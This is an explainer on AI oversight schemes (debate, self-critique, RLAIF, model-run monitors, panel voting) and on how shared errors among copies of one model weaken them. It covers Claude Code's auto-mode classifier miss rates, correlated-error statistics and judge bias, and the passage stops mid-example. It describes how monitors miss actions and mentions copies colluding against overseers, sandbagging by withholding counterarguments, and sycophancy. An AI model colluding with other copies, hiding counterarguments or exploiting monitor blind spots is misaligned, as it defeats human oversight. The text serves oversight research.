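# Agreement among copies of one AI model as a weakness in AI oversight

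## What are debate, critique and monitoring by copies of one model?

AI oversight means using AI systems to check, grade or correct the work of AI systems. Developers use it when people lack the time or skill to check the work themselves, and the checker is often another copy of the model that did the work. Two copies can debate each other in front of a judge. One copy can criticise or score what another wrote, or watch its actions and block the dangerous ones. A group of copies can discuss a question and vote. All of these schemes rely on some copy objecting when another is wrong. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the debate scheme in 2018, and by 2026 AI companies had built model-run monitors into everyday products.

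### What a copy is

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A copy (or instance) is one running session of that model. A company can run many copies at once, all using the same weights. Each copy can have a different context, which is the text it works from, including its instructions, its assigned role, documents and anything other copies have written. Even two copies with the same context can give different answers, because at each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

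Copies of one model have the same knowledge and the same gaps because they share the same training. Telling a copy to act as a strict auditor gives it no new knowledge of auditing, though it may change which parts of the shared knowledge it uses. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in an early ChatGPT model. Copies tended to give different answers where the model was uncertain. Where it was confident, they gave the same answer and were very hard to talk out of it. Giving the copies different personas (professor, doctor, mathematician) raised the accuracy of their discussion from 71.1% to 74.2% on an exam-style test, but the test had a hundred questions, so the gain was about three questions.

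In practice, the distinction between copies and relatives is not always clear. If a developer trains one copy further as a critic, its weights change and it becomes a close relative of the original. Models in the same family, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, are also relatives. How much of the worry about copies applies to relatives is an empirical question.

### Why people might need the help

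*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the difficulty of supervising a model as a series of levels. At the first level, a person can demonstrate the task and the model can imitate it. At the second, a person cannot do the task but can judge the result, such as an oddly built robot doing a backflip. At the third, the model's answer has flaws too subtle for a person to notice unless somebody points them out. At the next, the criticism may itself have a flaw that somebody else has to point out, and so on.

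Human approval is a poor training signal at that third level. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model may learn to give answers that look good but are wrong in ways that exploit the evaluator's biases. Researchers call the search for better signals scalable oversight. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

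Another reason is the volume of actions to review. In early 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still required its user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time they stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

### Adversarial debate

In adversarial debate two AI debaters compete to win over a judge. Irving and colleagues set out the game in five steps:

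1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads everything and picks the winner, for instance the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater gains what the other loses, and training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI debaters answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge, who knew none of this at the start, needs to check only the last point. The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

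Complexity theory suggests how much debate could extend a judge's reach. Let $H$ be a judge who can perform only quick checks. Alone, the judge can settle questions of the form $H(q)$. Given one proposed answer $x$, the judge can settle $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, the class NP. With a rebuttal $y$ as well, the judge can settle $\exists x \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, which means that some answer survives every reply. Each further turn adds a quantifier. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach that level.

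One of their examples also shows that the opponent has to find the error. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is false, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way and continue until one number is left, which the judge can test. The judge tests only that number, so if Bob believes the same wrong total as Alice, the false count stands.

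In the much more modest 2018 experiment, two players saw a handwritten digit, committed to rival claims about it, and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier acting as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate. However, the experimenters had told one player to lie, and both players chose their moves by searching through possible games. The result shows that truth can have an advantage in such a game, but not whether two copies of a model would disagree without being told to.

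Debate uses copies of one model so that the debaters are about equally strong. A much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute, and giving both the same weights removes the gap. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also describes debate as one agent trained against itself, and raises the question of whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than the judges at persuasion and deception.

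During training, the human sees the debate transcript. Afterwards the system can stop at step 2 and give only its answer, so the user sees no argument and has to trust that training made the answer honest. The reward for winning is therefore very important. Irving and colleagues reject the alternative of rewarding both debaters for honesty, because nobody has a definition of honesty to reward, and two debaters who share a reward could settle on statements that are consistent but false. They also worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to point out lies because they no longer practise it, so that the first to lie again wins.

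In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of what debate would have to deliver. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Their system is a hypothetical research agent that works inside an AI company and could sabotage the research, for example with false results. In training, the same agent plays both debaters. They argue that training brings the agent close to the best possible play, and that it is then wrong in at most a small fraction of cases. In their argument, continued training during use keeps the error rate from drifting past a limit $\varepsilon$, and errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

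This assumes that the human judgments behind the reward are reliable and that the rules defeat obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with feasible computation. It also assumes a low-stakes setting, meaning that $\rho k$ is small relative to everything at stake, where $\rho$ bounds the damage from any single decision and $k$ is the delay before retraining. The developer also needs an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the debaters are not holding back good moves, for example to keep humans from hearing a counterargument. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to supply that guarantee and do not think anyone can make a strong case on this basis yet.

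Their sketch adds a check for finished research papers. A version of the same model debates each paper $n$ times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Ten passes are strong evidence that a paper is sound if each debate had an independent chance of catching an error, but much weaker evidence if the model has a blind spot, a class of cases on which every copy tends to make the same mistake.

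### Self-critique and RLAIF

A critic is a copy that points out flaws. Saunders and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise texts and to criticise summaries. The model writes a summary and then a critique of it, and a person checks whether the alleged flaws are real. The model learned by imitating critiques that people had written, so no copy wins or loses. People who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

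Critique works only if the critic points out the flaw. Saunders and colleagues used one model as both writer and critic, so they expected the critic to "know" about any mistake the writer knew about. By the same reasoning, if the model can't recognize a flaw as the writer, it can't recognize it as the critic either. The researchers also found no clear sign that models' ability to explain what is wrong with an answer was catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad. So the critic may fail to point out a flaw even when the model can detect it.

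Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on scores from an AI judge instead of a human. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it to train an Anthropic assistant to be harmless. First, a model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful content, then repeatedly criticised its answers against written principles and revised them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the revised answers. This model then wrote two answers to each new prompt, and a feedback model, usually a plain pretrained language model, picked the less harmful one according to one of 16 principles. The researchers used about 183,000 of these AI choices, together with about 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, to train a preference model to score answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that score highly.

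The assistant earns reward for answers the AI judge prefers, but the judge is neither rewarded for catching a bad answer nor penalized for missing one. People supply the principles, some worked examples and the helpfulness comparisons. They do not label individual answers for harm, and they receive the finished assistant. In Bai and colleagues' test, crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human feedback.

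A copy has to object both when it critiques its own answer and when it chooses between two answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models produced about equally harmless rewrites without them. The choice matters a great deal, but when both answers share a fault, picking the better one may leave that fault in place. Bai and colleagues say AI supervision depends on the supervisor's abilities keeping pace with those of the system it supervises and on the supervisor's goals staying the intended ones.

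### Monitoring by the same model or family

A monitor flags dangerous or dishonest actions. Debate is still mostly a research proposal, but monitors are already in use. Anthropic launched "auto mode" for Claude Code on March 24, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In this mode, a Claude model handles approvals instead of the user.

When the agent proposes an action, file reads and edits inside the project go through without review, and anything riskier goes to a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass, with written reasoning, reviews whatever the first one flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries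 another approach, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person decides. The monitor is strictly a copy of the agent only when the agent also runs on Sonnet 4.6, and otherwise it is a related model.

No model receives a reward during this process. The classifier has to flag an action before it runs, or the user gets no warning. In Anthropic's own tests, it let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When it let one through, it had usually recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent.

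On August 7, 2026, the company announced that this arrangement would become the default on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at risk. Even so, the gap is so large that a fair assessment of AI oversight must consider how badly human reviewers can perform. The study also gives little reason to rely on people to catch what the monitor misses, since the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed.

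Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded these sessions, so part of the evidence that a model makes a good monitor rests on a model's judgment.

OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has an Auto-review mode. OpenAI has also used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among its most powerful models, to monitor nearly all the traffic of its internal coding agents. The monitor reads the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

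### Panel discussion

In a panel discussion, copies answer a question, read each other's answers, revise and then vote. Many papers call this "multi-agent debate", which is unfortunate, because it has little in common with the game that Irving and colleagues designed. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, keep the two apart and write the panel procedure down formally. If every member is a copy of one model $l$, it simplifies to

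$$g_i^{t} \sim l\big(q,\; g_i^{t-1},\; \{g_j^{t-1}\}_{j \neq i}\big)$$

where $g_i^t$ is the response of copy $i$ in round $t$. Each copy draws a new response given the question, its own last response and everyone else's. After the final round the majority answer wins.

Du and colleagues used three copies and two rounds in most of their tests. On arithmetic problems, a single copy scored 67.0%, a majority vote without discussion scored 69.0%, and a panel discussion scored 81.8%. On school mathematics, the panel scored 85.0% and the vote 81.0%, but each figure has an uncertainty of three to four points, so the gain could be noise. In some cases the panel reached the right answer even though every copy began with a wrong one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done.

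The copies receive no training or reward for this, only a prompt asking them to update their answers in light of the others'. The human receives one agreed answer. The panel can correct itself only if a copy says during the revisions what is wrong with an answer the others hold, or at least refuses to adopt it. Du and colleagues found their copies rather "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn produced longer discussions and better answers. Some panels settled on a wrong answer, which the copies then confidently affirmed.

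Adversarial debate rewards copies of a model for disagreeing, while a panel discussion aims at agreement. A debater that gives in to a false claim risks losing, whereas a panel member that gives in is largely following its instructions. Evidence that panels drift into error therefore doesn't prove that adversarial debate fails, nor does a judge's improvement after hearing two opponents show that panels work.

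### The worry

In all four schemes, the human overseer takes silence or agreement as a sign that nothing is wrong, whether Bob raises no objection, the critic finds no flaw, the monitor lets the command through, or the panel is unanimous. But copies can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. They may make the same mistake without any contact because they have the same weights, or one may adopt what another wrote. Deliberate collusion against the overseer would look much the same from outside, but an honest model with a blind spot can produce the same failure.

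## How much does agreement among copies prove?

If an overseer puts a question to ten copies, none of which can see another's answer, and all ten answer alike, their agreement may be hardly more convincing than one copy's answer, because whatever misled the first may have misled the rest. The same agreement among ten people who had worked alone would be strong evidence. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for organisations that use groups of AI agents, warns that in such a group "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration".

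### Sampling noise and shared error

A copy may get a sum wrong in one run and right in the next because it chooses words partly at random. This is called sampling noise. A copy can also be wrong because the model's weights lead to the wrong answer in nearly every run, for instance because the model learned a false fact in training. Copies then make the same mistake, called a shared error, even if they have never seen each other's answers. Asking more copies averages out sampling noise but does not reduce shared errors.

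Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the two parts separately. They used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. The answers range over many powers of ten, so the researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means an estimate ten times too high. They wrote the error of answer $k$ to question $j$ as

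$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average error over all questions, $c_j$ is the further error common to all its answers to question $j$, and $u_{jk}$ is whatever remains in that one answer. Let $A$ be the variance of $c_j$ and $B$ the average variance of $u_{jk}$. The average of $N$ separate answers then has an expected squared error of $\mu^2 + A + B/N$. More copies shrink only the last term.

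Fifteen small and medium-sized open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) each answered 529 questions about 350 times. The question-level error $c_j$ accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance. Using a team of thirty copies instead of a single copy reduced error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, changed a team's error by about 1% at most.

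All fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so their guesses erred towards roughly a million. But this tendency explained only about 17% of the question-level error. Most of the error was specific to each question, so an overseer could not remove it with one simple correction.

Sampling noise matters much more in some other tasks. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which a vote over many samples from one model raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. A long calculation can go wrong at a different step in each run, while the runs without mistakes all reach the same number. The gain varies even within mathematics, and was only two points in Du and colleagues' arithmetic test. Making models larger does not seem to help, since *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model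 repeats across random samples stay as frequent or become more frequent as models get bigger.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. In it, a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer, and each voter is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If $p$ is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. With $p = 0.7$, a majority of three voters is right 78.4% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90.1% of the time. If $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, so a single voter does best.

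In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) describe such theorems as the technical core of the argument that democracies make good decisions in suitable circumstances. The hard condition to meet is independence, which means that once you know the right answer, learning that one voter got it wrong tells you nothing about whether the next one did.

Jurors' errors are rarely independent. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors do not observe guilt or innocence directly, but all rely on the same body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, a jury of twelve thousand will convict an innocent person just as a jury of twelve would. Shared weights affect copies of a model in much the same way as shared evidence affects jurors.

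Whether copies make errors independently can greatly affect how confident an overseer should be when they agree. Suppose both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at the start, and a model is right 70% of the time. One copy's answer then justifies 70% confidence. Agreement among three independent voters with the same accuracy justifies 92.7% confidence. If the copies share all their errors, agreement among three of them still justifies only 70%.

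*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) studies language models that stand in for human voters. It proves that if each of $K$ runs errs independently with probability at most $\delta < 1/2$, the majority is wrong with probability at most $\exp(-2K(1/2-\delta)^2)$, which falls quickly as $K$ grows. The actual runs were far from independent. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for 99.3–99.6% of the people it represented, and Llama did so for 84–90%. For the group that the models represented worst, five runs gave no detectable improvement over one.

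Copies can make the same mistake without influencing one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that on a fixed question the remaining errors of two teammates were practically uncorrelated (between −0.010 and +0.032). Each copy makes its own random draw, but all the copies draw from the same distribution, and the probability $p$ of a right answer changes from question to question. More copies push the majority towards the truth on a question the model gets right 95% of the time, but towards the error on one it gets right 20% of the time, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for poor voters. A model's average accuracy can be respectable even when it faces both kinds of question.

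### The effective number of voters

Statisticians have a simple way to express how much a group of correlated voters is worth. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of two voters over a set of questions, so that 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always err together. If each of $n$ votes has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

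An average of $m$ independent votes has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten copies with $\rho = 0.5$ count as $10/5.5$, or about 1.8 independent voters. A hundred such copies count as 1.98, and adding more can never bring the total above 2, because the formula's upper limit is $1/\rho$. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective size of a large group. At $\rho = 0.1$, a thousand voters count as about ten (*Odds Law*, 2026). Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

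In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906. Thirty copies therefore counted as about 1.1.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) used a mathematics competition for AI systems to test an intuitive remedy, which is to give each copy a different method, such as trying small cases first or working backwards from the goal. It concluded that the idea was wrong. Using a better model mattered much more than varying the prompts.

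### Three monitors and one blind spot

A set of monitors may need only one alarm, rather than a majority vote, to catch a bad action. Suppose three copies of a model watch an AI agent, and each misses 20% of its bad actions. If the misses are independent, only $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of bad actions get past all three. A developer might reasonably deploy a system with that miss rate.

Now suppose that 15% of bad actions lie in a blind spot that all the copies share, and that the other misses are independent. Each monitor still misses 20% overall, so its miss rate $q$ outside the blind spot must satisfy $0.15 + 0.85q = 0.20$, which gives $q \approx 5.9\%$. The chance that all three miss is

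$$0.15 + 0.85\,q^3 \approx 15.02\%.$$

That is almost nineteen times the figure for independent monitors. A developer who had tested each monitor separately would have seen no difference between the two cases.

Correlated misses can be less harmful than this. Suppose instead that 40% of bad actions are hard to spot, and that each copy independently has a 50% chance of catching a hard one and always catches the rest. Each copy again misses 20% of bad actions, but each extra copy makes it less likely that a hard one gets past all of them.

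| Number of monitors | Missed by all: independent misses | Missed by all: hard actions | Missed by all: shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5% | 15.0% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 0.04% | 15.0% |

The effective number of voters is a poor guide to this difference. With hard actions the misses correlate at 0.375, so ten monitors count as only 2.3 voters, and yet together they miss just one bad action in 2,500. The formula measures how widely the average vote varies. An overseer with a one-alarm rule cares about cases where every copy fails, and for that it matters whether there are actions that no copy will ever flag. (A one-alarm rule has its own price, since every added monitor can also raise false alarms.)

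*Odds Law* makes a similar distinction for majority votes. If the circumstances that voters share add noise but never make the group worse than chance, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly. Adding more copies doesn't help in situations that make the whole group wrong.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem decades before anyone ran copies of a language model. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system follows the majority. If one of three programs has a fault, the other two can outvote it, as long as different programmers make different mistakes.

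*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it on a million more.

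Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when their individual failure rates would imply about 126 if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so having programmers at two universities did not prevent shared failures.

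Some of the faults show why. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. About half of the faults involved at least two programs.

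Knight and Leveson's result came from one small application, and they claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about what they had done.

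These programmers were different people with different educations, yet they made mistakes in the same places, partly because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Copies of one model face the same hard parts and also share the same weights. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification, which makes the question practical again.

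### Different models, similar mistakes

Different models make the same mistakes surprisingly often, which suggests that shared weights are not the main cause of shared error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, called Helm. For each pair of models, the paper took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong option.

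When both models in a pair answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed somewhat more than others. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

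Part of this agreement comes from the questions themselves, because a wrong option can be so tempting that nearly everyone picks it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among 15 models scored only 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%.

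Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors distort an AI judge's scores by using one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. If the judge and a weaker model both give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct, so the weaker model's score is too high. A model better than the judge loses marks when it is right and the judge is wrong. Scores tended to be most inflated for models from the judge's own company.

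### CAPA and the scores that judges give

Comparing models by how often they agree has a flaw, which is that good models agree simply because both are right. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, written $\kappa_p$:

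$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions $x$ in a dataset $D$:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here $O(x)$ is the set of options for a question and $p_1(o)$ is the probability the first model gives to option $o$. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two independent models of the same quality would reach. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, then

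$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers accidental agreement on a wrong one. For example, if two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options, chance agreement is $0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52$. If their actual agreement rate is 0.76, then $\kappa_p = 0.24/0.48 = 0.5$, or half the agreement possible beyond chance. A value of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a negative value means they agree less. Unlike older measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

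Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models like themselves by having 9 judges mark answers from 39 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard questions from 14 subjects. They kept 8,707 questions that can also be answered without seeing the options. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate the CAPA values and the models' true accuracies. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong using their own knowledge instead of an answer key.

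Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Better models also tend to resemble good judges, so some of the correlation could reflect quality. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges.

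In a second analysis, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models further trained to follow instructions.

This trend is worrying for oversight, but it does not mean that better models are wrong together more often. If two models each err 30% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.3, both are wrong on 15.3% of questions. If two better models each err 10% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.6, both are wrong on 6.4%. The second pair is safer, but its second opinion is less valuable. If errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 9% of questions in the first pair and 1% in the second, so someone who assumed independence would underestimate the second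 pair's joint errors by a factor of about six. Goel and colleagues worry that people will rely more on AI judges as mistakes become harder for humans to find.

Their experiment shows only a correlation. The researchers say that proving a cause would require a way to make a model less similar without making it worse. They could measure similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and the judges were open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Gemma 2 and Ministral series, which are well behind current systems.

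CAPA can also mislead people designing a set of monitors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes errors on items a committee should approve from errors on items it should reject. A single agreement score mixes the two. Monitors might agree about thousands of harmless commands, but that is weak evidence of whether they miss the same dangerous ones. The paper therefore recommends using agreement scores only as a first screen, followed by separate estimates from labelled cases.

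### Tests on newer models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) repeated the exercise with more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The nine judges came from seven developers. In the main test they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

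The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The predicted figure for nine independent judges of the same quality was 94%. New prompts and a higher temperature made practically no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation.

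In Kohli's data, all nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than divided ones, with the majority right on 90.9% of unanimous items and only 63.1% of the others. An overseer can reasonably trust a unanimous panel more than a divided one, but nine matching votes are far from conclusive.

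Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets. That comparison may be biased in the humans' favor, since the reference answers came from the same annotators.

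Studies of other panels give similar numbers. *RoPoLL* (2026) found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 in a pool of 13 AI judges, which makes the pool equivalent to at most 1.4 to 2.0 independent voters. The highest correlation came from a dataset in which GPT-4 had written the reference labels. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, and they counted as about 2.6 independent votes. That panel still did better than any of its members, so a panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low.

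### From different models to exact copies

Most of these experiments compare different models rather than copies of one model. Different models share much of their training text, and they face the same hard questions and the same errors in the answer key. Exact copies share all of that and their weights too, so they should correlate more strongly than different models. The one direct comparison suggests that they do.

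| Experiment | Task | Copies of one model | Same family | Different models or families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Rough estimates | 0.906 | not given | 0.591 |
| SynthAVE | Product labels | not given | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli | Sentence pairs | not given | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The rows measure error in different ways, so only the comparisons within a row mean much. The results also differ on whether models from the same family are more alike. In *SynthAVE*, judges from one family were clearly more alike, but Kohli found only a small difference, and the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel came from different developers. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that interpret images, argues on theoretical grounds that a family with nearly identical errors adds about one effective vote, however many members it has.

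Results for different models cannot replace a test of copies. Two copies at a high temperature could in principle correlate less than two different models that always give their most likely answer, because each copy would add its own noise. This noise also affects CAPA. When CAPA compares a model with itself, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average of $\sum_o p(o)^2$, which reaches 1 only if the model is certain of every answer. We also cannot infer from Goel and colleagues' trend across models from different developers whether two copies of a stronger model share more errors than two copies of a weaker one. *Too Consistent to Detect* comes closer to testing this, since it samples one model repeatedly.

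Most of these experiments also differ from monitoring because every model answers the same question from the same text. A monitor reads an agent's commands, so it might notice a flaw that the agent, a copy of the same model, overlooked while writing code. Goel and colleagues' judges come closest to this arrangement, but they marked exam answers rather than an agent's commands.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also caution that shared knowledge, quirks of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would all produce the pattern they found, although an audit of the key suggested that its mistakes explained only a small part of it. The figure of 0.906 is good evidence that copies can be almost redundant. But the models tested had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and ran with their extended reasoning modes switched off, so it would be a mistake to use the figure in a calculation about a large reasoning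 model that monitors a coding agent.

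## What happens when copies read each other's answers?

Copies that can read each other's answers can agree because one adopted another's answer, not only because they share errors. Conformity is when a copy shifts towards an answer because other copies gave it, without aiming to deceive the overseer. It can help or harm, since a panel's majority may turn from wrong to right during discussion (a correction) or from right to wrong (a collapse). Experiments have found many of both, and researchers disagree about whether discussion works better than letting each copy think again alone.

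### Why copies converge

A copy may treat another copy's answer as evidence, which is often sensible, but it will change its own answer too easily if it wrongly assumes that the other copies' errors are independent. Suppose a copy thinks answer A is 75% likely to be right and B 25%, then reads that two other copies chose B. If it assumes that each is right 70% of the time and that their errors are independent, the odds on A fall from 3 to $3 \times (3/7)^2 \approx 0.55$, and it should switch to B. But if the two copies always make the same mistakes, the second answer adds no evidence. The odds on A are then $3 \times 3/7 \approx 1.29$, and the copy should keep its answer.

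Training on human preferences may also make copies agreeable. Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with its user rather than telling the truth. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) suggest that this habit carries over to discussions between copies because preference training discourages confrontation and dissent. Du and colleagues also suspected that preference training made their copies "agreeable". The explanation is plausible, but Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test the models from before preference training, so their experiment cannot show that this training is the cause.

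The third route is a cascade, in which reviewers work one after another and later ones defer to earlier ones. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this mechanism in 1992. Suppose several copies review a program in turn. The program is equally likely to be safe or flawed, and each copy's own inspection gives the right result 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each copy sees the earlier verdicts but not the inspections behind them, and it reports whichever verdict is more likely to be right. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it reports what it found itself. Now suppose the program is flawed:

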